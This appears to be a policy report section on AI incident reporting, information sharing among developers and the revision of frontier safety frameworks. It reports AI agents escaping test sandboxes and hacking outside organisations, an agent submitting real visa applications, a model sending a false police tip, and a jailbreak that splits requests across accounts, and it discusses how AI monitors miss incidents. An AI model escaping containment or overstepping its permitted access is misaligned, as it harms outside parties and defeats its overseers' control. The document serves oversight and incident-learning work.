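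Governments can also be secretive about their own procedures. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. It makes sense to keep test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models to answer them, but keeping the procedure secret mostly prevents developers outside the discussions from knowing what officials would want from them.

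Some information could help people cause harm if it leaked. A collection of jailbreaks would be useful to anyone who obtained it, and a detailed account of how a model assisted with a pathogen could serve as instructions. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with six recipients and 63% with a hundred.

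The sender can first tell the few organisations able to fix a flaw, and tell others later. It can also describe the flaw without including a working example. For example, knowing that "splitting requests between accounts defeats our filter" is enough for another developer to test its own filter, but much less useful to an attacker than the exact requests. This doesn't work as well for open-weight models, because a flaw in downloaded copies stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs them.

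### Receiving without giving

Suppose six companies belong to an exchange. Preparing a finding for the other five costs a company $300,000 in staff time and lost advantage, and the finding is worth $100,000 to each of them. Sharing it creates $500,000 of value, but the company that shared it receives none of that. If all six share one finding, each gains a net $200,000. If one company withholds its finding while the others share, it gains the full $500,000 and the other five gain $100,000 each. If every company reasons this way, none of them shares.

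Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to share information. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began pooling their methods for detecting Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American models. All three lose money to this copying, so each benefits from helping to detect it. They have much less reason to tell one another about embarrassing safeguard failures.

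An exchange could require members to contribute findings in return for access, but counting contributions would encourage trivial ones. It would be better to specify which findings members must share. The rule might cover any jailbreak that works on more than half of a standard set of harmful requests, with a deadline of one week. An evaluator that tests every member's models could then look for unreported jailbreaks and ask the developer when it first knew about them. Hospitals and small software projects should be exempt, since they have little to share until an incident affects them, when the exchange will need their reports.

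Governments, too, can collect information without sharing their own. An agency that receives test results from five developers may send nothing back, because secrecy is safer for each official. It may also prefer not to disclose a software flaw that its own hackers can use. Developers could ask for a reply to every capability finding within two weeks, even if the reply only says whether the agency knows of anyone trying to cause the harm in question. A reply that it knows of nobody would also be useful, provided the agency says how hard it has looked.

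## Reporting incidents and learning from them

Sharing information before harm occurs prevents some incidents, but not all. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer. A developer that handles such an event well can find a mistake in its threat model that no planned test had revealed.

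In October, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a procedure for doing this. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running programs or sending emails. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

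### What counts as an incident

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator set. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or writes to strangers may qualify, even if no hacking is involved.

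If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies don't treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident, because someone instructed the agent. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative.

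This distinction helps a developer decide what to revise. After an attack through a web page, the developer should look at how its model handles untrusted text. After a control incident, it should look at how it contains the agent and what in training made the agent act that way.

The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to reach an outside server and fail because the network blocks it. The attempt is still evidence about the agent.

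The definitions are not yet stable. In a statement four days after the document came out, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which would exclude many events inside a developer's own systems. The wider definition is better for learning, because an escape that stays inside the company has the same causes as one that doesn't. The agencies also ask developers to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores as an area for future work. Until they settle on a scale, companies may rate similar incidents differently.

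### The response, step by step

Security teams already respond to incidents in four standard phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. He made this argument in an abstract for a workshop that NIST (2026) held in May. More than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and NIST's plans include updating its general response guidelines.

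The October practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. For a developer that wants to learn from an incident, it is useful to rearrange them slightly:

| Step | Federal practices | What the developer should have at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | The time of the event and a first severity score |
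| Contain | Mitigate and shut down the activity | A stopped agent and intact records |
| Notify | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government | A short notice in the hands of everyone who must act |
| Investigate | Collect, retain and analyse evidence | An account of what happened and why |
| Correct | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A new control that has passed a test |
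| Tell others | Share information publicly | A description that other developers can use |
| Change the threat model or test | No practice of its own | A dated revision |

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that manages stock for a simulated warehouse, and the agent orders 300 chairs from a real wholesaler.

How badly an incident turns out depends largely on what the developer did beforehand. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent access only to what its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list where possible, and running it on machines that are discarded after one use. They also advise developers to write down how they will respond to defined scenarios and to run drills. Developers should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is a demanding assumption, because many organisations run a badly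 configured server for years without trouble only because nobody happens to look at it, and an agent running overnight may check every system it can reach.

The developer then has to notice the order. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone, according to Johnson. A monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches, particularly if the developer trained both in a similar way. The developer can estimate how many incidents the monitor misses by planting fake ones in the logs. If the monitor catches 12 of 20 planted incidents and finds 6 real ones, the real total is probably nearer 10 than 6, assuming the real ones are about as hard to spot.

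Containment has to be quick. If the agent places an order every two minutes and the engineer on call takes twenty minutes to wake up and log in, the wholesaler receives ten more orders. The agencies therefore recommend automated enforcement and a fast way to stop an agent. The agent may have left behind copies of the model, stored instructions or channels to other agents, so the developer also has to look for these after stopping it.

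A hasty response to an incident can destroy the evidence. If the developer discards the machine after each run, its records are lost unless the logs are stored elsewhere, where the agent can't alter them. Before deleting anything, the developer should freeze the machine and cut its network connection at the same time.

The wholesaler should hear next, before anyone knows the cause. The agencies put reporting in the last of their five stages, but they also say to apply the practices throughout. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

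According to ExecutiveGov, CISA had already published a checklist for voluntary reports, which covers what happened, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affected. A first notice to the wholesaler could be as short as this: "Between 02:10 and 02:32 on Tuesday, an AI agent we were testing placed 11 orders with you. Please don't ship them. We have stopped the agent and don't yet know why it did this. We will write again by Friday. You can reach the engineer in charge at this number." A copy should go to the government contact.

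Investigators ask why at each level. The agent reached the wholesaler because the test machine had open internet access. An engineer had needed that access for an earlier test and never closed it. Nobody saw the orders because the monitor looked for malicious code, and the orders for chairs contained none. The wholesaler accepted the orders because it gives new business customers 30 days to pay. If the developer had stopped at the first answer, it would have closed one connection and left the monitor unchanged.

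Before restarting the test, the developer should check that the correction works. Suppose the agent placed real orders in about one run in 50. Twenty clean runs prove little, because even an uncorrected agent has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of placing no real orders in 20 runs. It takes about 150 clean runs to reduce that chance to 5%. These runs should use a fake wholesaler so that a failure harms nobody. The agencies want executives to be told the risks before they take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, which gives the engineers a reason to write the risks down.

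Other developers need the general lesson from an incident more than an account of what happened. For example, a developer who reads "Our monitor missed ordinary business actions because it looked only for attack code" can check their own monitor for the same gap that day.

The developer's threat model had assumed that an agent with no payment card can't spend money, but the 30-day credit terms proved this wrong. The revised model should therefore treat internet access as access to credit, and the next evaluation should include simulated suppliers that offer it. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), none of the ten federal practices mentions revising the threat model in its title, although the agencies ask for root-cause analysis and an after-action report. Such a report can go unused for a year, so someone needs to be responsible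 for changing the threat model by a set date.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandboxes during a model evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had acknowledged the incident by 18 August, when it announced a two-week pause in some training. METR published the results of an outside investigation on 26 August. OpenAI also published its own technical report and notified the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. By mid-October the AI Office had judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

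The stronger isolation, network controls and monitoring that OpenAI added during the pause make it harder for an agent to escape, or easier to notice when one does. They do less to reduce an agent's tendency to try, and that tendency matters more once customers run the model on networks OpenAI doesn't control.

This response was fairly open by the standards of that summer, since an outside body examined the breach and published its findings within weeks. But OpenAI agreed to the inquiry voluntarily, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the limited scope of such investigations left important questions unanswered.

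### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, along with other unintended actions by its models. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised.

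About five months passed between the first filings and publication. Hoefer dates the filings and the disclosure but not the discovery, which is the most informative date. If Anthropic found the May filings only after August, its monitoring missed them for months and it needs better monitors. If it found them in May or June, either its correction failed or it didn't apply the correction to the tests that ran in August, and it needs better checks on corrections.

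A sampling check might well have caught the filings. If each was in a separate test run and Anthropic's staff had read a random 5% of runs, they would have had about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing at least one.

The federal practices suggest an obvious correction: let the test machine connect only to the practice site. Revising the threat model is harder. The AI model seems to have been trying to finish its task, so a developer that looks only for hostile behaviour would not have expected what it did. Test environments often break, and evaluators could break them on purpose to see what the agent does next.

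The same disclosure also reports that in July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detection and reporting, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. At the current pace, capabilities grow about 1.5-fold in two months, so a lesson that comes this late may concern a model the developer is already replacing.

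### What the law requires

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report an escape like these, although the White House's new AI task force demanded immediate disclosure in October. The binding rules are those of the states and the EU:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
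| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" with the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |

California's definition is narrow. It covers theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it.

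In the EU, a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. That definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face incident as well. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

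OpenAI may therefore have told the AI Office about something it had no strict duty to report. The EU rules also don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The AI Office can investigate by itself, as it is doing now, but other developers have no right to the findings.

A weakness of California's deadline is that it runs from discovery, so it never starts for a company that never reads its logs. If the false police tip had been a reportable incident, Anthropic could have comfortably met the 15-day limit, even though the police heard about the problem more than two months after the tip arrived. Shortening the limit to 72 hours, as New York and Illinois will, doesn't fix this. A legislature could instead require developers to report both when an incident happened and when they found it, and publish each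 company's typical gap. Developers with poor monitoring would then look bad, which they currently don't.

### Why reports go missing

An incident can be missed at several stages before it is reported to a regulator. The monitor may not flag it, and the victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible, or whose agent it was. The chair wholesaler, for example, sees 11 orders that look like any other customer's until the bill goes unpaid. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and the federal agencies recommend a channel through which outsiders can report to the developer. The channel depends on the tracing, because outsiders need to know which developer to contact.

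After detecting an event, the company decides whether it counts as an incident and how to tell people. The narrow definitions make it easy to decide that it doesn't count. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

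Other disclosure rules don't fill the gap. A study found only 4 of 307 AI incidents in companies' securities filings. Companies file these documents to tell investors about things that could affect the value of their shares, which helps explain the low number. Twenty incomplete visa applications cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars almost nothing, even if they reveal a lot about its model.

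Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from reporting incidents candidly, just as it discourages them from sharing safeguard failures. Some of this fear may be exaggerated at present, because the main US computer-crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, and it is unclear who that would be when an AI agent acted by itself. But the law could change, and ordinary negligence claims don't require intent. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early. As with safeguard failures, this protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes.

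In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own scheme for reporting misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against what people intended. A company scheme can cover minor events that no law would cover, and those are the most common. Its weakness is that the company chooses what to include. To check for omissions, an outside evaluator could draw a random sample of the developer's test logs each quarter, look for incidents, and count how many the scheme had already recorded.

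When reporting improves, the number of reports should rise, at least at first. A developer that reports 40 near misses this year after 5 last year may have become more dangerous, or it may have fixed its monitor. Planting test incidents helps distinguish these explanations. If the monitor caught 20% of planted incidents last year and 80% this year, there were about 25 real near misses last year and 50 this year, so the true number roughly doubled while the reported number rose eightfold. If a newspaper ranked developers by raw report counts, the ranking would mostly reflect how honestly they report, and developers would soon report less.

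### Independent investigation or ordinary security

GovAI wants lawmakers to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up checks that they made the changes they promised. The policy analyst Satya Thallam argues instead that ordinary security standards would have prevented the failures. If so, developers mostly need to follow the standards that banks and hospitals already follow, and a new system of investigations would distract them from doing so.

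A lot of evidence supports Thallam's view. Johnson reports that cybersecurity experts have said the test environments of summer 2026 lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. Much of the federal document is also ordinary security practice. Least privilege and restricted network access are old ideas, and the agencies cross-reference their advice to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. A connection limited to the practice site would have stopped all 20 visa applications, whatever the model was trying to do.

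But it would have stopped them without revealing that the model was inclined to send them, unless somebody recorded the blocked attempts. After release, customers will give the same model open internet access because their work requires it, and a safeguard that existed only in the laboratory won't protect them. Ordinary standards are a good way to run a test safely, but they don't explain why the agent left its task. The developer has to know this before it can revise its training or predict the next model's behaviour.

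Thallam is also making a claim about causes. To check whether a standard control would have prevented a particular breach, an investigator has to reconstruct what the agent did and find the point where the control would have stopped it. The logs that could settle this for the 2026 breaches belong to the developers. If anything, then, Thallam's position is a further reason to investigate, and the investigator could well conclude that the company should have closed the connection.

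Ordinary security is not a good model for learning from incidents either. Shostack, in *Lesson-learning workstream*, argues that every industry concerned with safety has a process for publishing the details of its failures, except cybersecurity, which "has yet to reach this milestone". If AI developers adopted the security industry's standards but also its habit of not publishing these details, they would have fewer incidents but learn little from each.

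It is also hard to decide who should investigate an incident. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established incident response firms. A serious case probably needs both, because the small organisations understand models better and the firms are better at reconstructing a break-in. An investigation's independence depends more on who sets the questions and who can publish the answers than on which organisation investigates.

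Lawmakers would also have to decide which cases are "sufficiently serious", since investigating every blocked connection would be excessive. Two workable triggers are an agent acting on systems that belong to someone outside the developer and its contractors, and an incident recurring after the developer reported correcting it. The Hugging Face case meets the first trigger, and so do the visa applications, even though they caused almost no harm.

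### Near-miss reporting in aviation

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of learning. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what an approach clearance allowed them to do. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

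The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing reports and has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the FAA. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents.

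People report more when they are protected. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report mistakes without punishment, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of the increase probably came from controllers reporting a larger share of their mistakes.

The effect on safety is much harder to establish. Fatal airline accidents have become far rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also adopted ground-proximity alarms, collision-avoidance equipment and better crew training over the same period. The reports probably helped engineers and trainers decide what to fix, but nobody can say how much this contributed to the improvement. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

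Some of the system would transfer to AI fairly easily. A developer's engineers could report near misses to a body that has no power to fine their employer, and the body could publish the pattern without the names. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers may still be able to tell which one a report is about. Anyone who reads the news would recognize Anthropic, for example, in a report about an agent that filed visa applications.

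Aviation and AI also differ in who would report incidents. Pilots have a strong personal interest in safety because they are on the aircraft, and tens of thousands of them work at competing airlines. A near miss at an AI developer may have only two witnesses, both of whom own shares in the company. The FAA's leniency also covers honest mistakes by individuals, whereas a developer that releases a model with a known fault has made a business decision, and there is no reason for a reporting scheme to excuse that.

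Lessons also last longer in aviation, where an aircraft type can fly for forty years and a report from 1990 may still be useful. An AI developer may replace a model within months, so reports about one model's quirks go out of date quickly. Reports about test environments, monitors and network rules should stay useful for longer, because the next model will run in many of the same environments.

Aviation has mandatory as well as voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents and serious incidents, and in the United States the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them independently of both the airline and the FAA. The voluntary near-miss system developed alongside these requirements. AI developers who cite aviation in support of confidential, penalty-free reporting leave out the mandatory reporting and independent investigation.

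## Revising the framework and checking the revision

After investigating an incident, a developer still has to change its rules, and the change can weaken them as easily as improve them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to meet a fixed safety standard whatever its rivals did. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting a framework that dated mostly from December 2023. Outsiders can judge such changes only if the developer explains what it changed and what evidence prompted the change.

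### Matching the change to the evidence

A developer can revise at least six parts of a framework, and evidence that justifies changing one part may be irrelevant to another. For example, a filter's failure does not justify raising a capability threshold.

| Part | Evidence that should change it | Poor reason to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | Harm or a near miss by a route nobody had written down | The route is hard to test |
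| Test | Scores near the maximum, or models that recognise the test | The newest model failed it |
| Threshold | Trials or incidents showing that harm begins at a different level of capability | A model is about to cross it |
| Response | Red-team results, incidents, or counts of legitimate users it blocked | A rival does without it |
| Review interval | A new estimate of the doubling time or the response lag | No review has found anything yet |
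| Decision rights | A decision that came too late, or from someone with a stake in the launch | The person in charge said no |

A short record of each revision lets a later reader check the match. In the ransomware example, where a gang split its requests between five accounts, the record might read:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What changed | The red team must try splitting each request between accounts. Until now it tested only single conversations. |
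| Evidence | The near miss of 21 April |
| Approved by | The head of security. The head of product objected to the cost. |
| Direction | Tightens |
| Next check | 5 August. We expect the new monitor to catch at least 80 of 100 split requests. |

The last entry includes a prediction, so the developer will learn something in August whether the monitor catches 95 requests or 40. Developers often tighten one rule and loosen another in the same update, then describe the whole update as an improvement. Each change should therefore have a separate record, with its own line for whether it tightens or loosens the rule.

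### What three developers changed, and why

| Developer and date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Allowed six months of accumulated improvements between full assessments, up from three | Loosens | Practicality |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Stopped requiring stronger safeguards automatically when a model can copy itself and survive unaided | Loosens | New judgement of the threat |
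| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Loosens | New judgement of the threat |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Turned its strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry | Loosens | Competition, practicality and unclear test results |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Let rivals' releases affect what it would release | Loosens | Competition |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Published a second framework with a yearly assessment | Tightens | Law |
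| OpenAI, August 2026 | Made monitoring mandatory in its most capable training runs | Tightens | New evidence |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Added a lower level of capability that triggers a response, and raised a security standard | Tightens | New judgement of the threat |

None of the five changes that loosened a rule was justified by citing a trial or incident that showed the old rule was too strict. Where Anthropic drew on experience, it had mostly learned how hard its rules were to apply, not that the models were less dangerous.

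### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow. Its policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, ends with a changelog, and Anthropic gives reasons for most changes. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The changelog doesn't label changes as tighter or looser, and it doesn't set dates for checking them. Its entry for the largest rewrite is two sentences and a link.

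Anthropic had good reason to lengthen the interval between assessments, having found that a three-month schedule pushed its teams to test frequently rather than develop more thorough tests and better methods. But capabilities were then doubling only about half as fast as they are now, and a scheduled date for reviewing the change would have prompted Anthropic to reconsider it as the pace rose. In addition to its regular Risk Reports, the company now publishes an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

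In the same update, Anthropic replaced a sixfold safety buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how much further progress would improve a model's performance. It dropped the buffer because evaluators could not predict precisely how large it needed to be. That is a weak reason, since uncertainty about the size of a margin usually calls for a larger one.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft by an employee. This is plausible, but the company made the change in the same month it first had to apply the standard. Google DeepMind did the opposite in April 2026. Its new security standard adds protection against insiders, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside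 analysis. Both companies could be right, because models improved a great deal in the eleven months between the two decisions.

The February 2026 rewrite changed the purpose of Anthropic's policy. Under the first version, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone.

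Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the thresholds had not produced the agreement about risk that the company hoped for. Second, governments had acted slowly and had come to favour competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels were more than any single company could achieve alone. The think tank RAND, for example, describes its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

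Anthropic learned the first of these by using its own thresholds, and other developers can learn from it too. Anthropic's argument about competition rests on a prediction that if a careful developer pauses and others don't, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The timing also invites suspicion, because in the same month the company acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help states' weapons programmes.

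In its favour, Anthropic explained the change openly and chose not to define the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy. It also added Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and some outside review. But outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The rewrite seems to reflect both real lessons about testing and a retreat from the promise to pause.

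Four smaller revisions followed in under five months. Two of them changed the threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic counts the rate as doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. METR estimated in October that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before, so whether the threshold has been met may soon depend on this wording.

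### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework tightened some rules and loosened others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for showing that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that it might now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were split on the update. The exception for matching a rival's release invites the same "risk creep" as Moonshot's reasoning about Kimi K3.1 Pro.

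In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as well as hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI's legal staff oversee revisions and decide which are necessary, though the heads of safety and preparedness can propose changes. Legal oversight suits a document written for regulators, but lawyers are less likely than evaluators to notice that a threat model is out of date, so evaluators should also be able to force a review.

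The third revision followed the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitor samples every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing power required.

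This is a good example of evidence leading to the right kind of change. The change still leaves a gap, because OpenAI has to estimate a model's capability to know whether the rule applies, and a wrong estimate was the original problem. Monitoring a random sample of the less capable runs would show whether the company had set the cut-off too high.

OpenAI's practice then changed faster than its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the critical level. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify this was in preparation. No finished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework appears to have been published by early December. At the current pace, capabilities would have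 doubled since OpenAI announced the rewrite. A developer in this position could publish dated interim rules in one place, so that outsiders know which parts of the old framework still apply.

Decision rights can change without a new version of the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. A revision record that covered changes in staff and authority would have shown which account was correct.

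### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. The latest (2026) introduces "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards at a lower capability than the existing critical levels. The company reasons that significant risks may appear earlier than the severe ones it was already watching for. The earlier trigger gives it more time to respond.

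Two other provisions let Google DeepMind change its standard without issuing a new version of the framework. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may raise that threshold if it judges the model still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the test turned out to be too easy, but it would also let a developer avoid acting on a valid warning. The company may also judge a release partly by how much risk it adds to that already posed by other developers' models. It should publish a record each time it uses either provision, because a reader who compared only the numbered versions would miss the change.

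### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51% overall, which they call the "peer ceiling".

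| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another. In risk analysis, even the best practices reach only 28%, so companies would have to develop methods that none of them has yet written into a framework.

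Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification". They argue that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening without changelogs that give reasons. Explicit risk tolerances would help because readers could see when a company accepted more risk than before, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining them.

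The study measures written commitments, which may differ from practice, and scoring them requires judgement. A company that deletes a promise it never kept would get a lower score while behaving as before. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, so they don't show whether Anthropic's rewrite or OpenAI's second framework would rank higher or lower.

### Loosening a rule

Developers should remove rules that turn out to be useless, because evaluators who run a useless test have less time for better ones, and a useless filter blocks legitimate users. If developers could never remove a rule, they would also hesitate to adopt one on weak evidence.

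A rule that has never stopped anything may still be useful. Suppose a test takes two evaluators three weeks every quarter and hasn't flagged a model in two years. The evaluators can run it on a model deliberately trained to have the dangerous behaviour. If the test misses the behaviour, they should repair or replace it. If the test catches it, earlier models probably lacked the behaviour, and the evaluators might run the test less often. They can check a filter by comparing how well attackers do with and without it. If attackers do no better without the filter, perhaps because another safeguard stops the same requests, the developer can remove it.

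To judge whether a developer revised a threshold because it learned something or because it was backing away from its commitment, a reader can start with the timing. In the ransomware example, the threshold was 10 working attacks and the model produced 14. If the developer then raised the threshold to 16, it would look as though it had chosen the number to let the model through. The change would be much more credible if the developer had announced a trial beforehand, with a rule for lowering the threshold as well as raising it, and people like the gang had then failed with a model that scored 15.

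The developer could also apply the old and new rules side by side for one round and publish both results, much as statistical agencies do when they change how they measure prices. If both rules lead to the same decision, the revision matters little for now. If the old rule would have stopped a release that the new one allows, someone more senior should have to approve the revision. Anthropic similarly requires its board and the trust to approve a Risk Report when a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

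A long series of revisions that loosen the rules is a weak warning sign. If the first rules were deliberately strict because nobody knew much, later revisions should relax more of them than they tighten as knowledge improves. They should still tighten some, particularly after a summer in which several developers' models escaped their test environments.

### Legal duties to update

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to assessing at least every 12 months whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must do this sooner if they have reason to think the answer to either question is no. They also keep a changelog explaining how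 and why they changed the framework, and send updates to the AI Office.

The Code treats reports on individual models separately. In its framework, OpenAI says it intends to comply by updating a model's report if the grounds for accepting the model's risk no longer hold, and by checking every six months whether its most capable models' reports need updating. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. The second exception is reasonable as long as the new model's launch isn't delayed.

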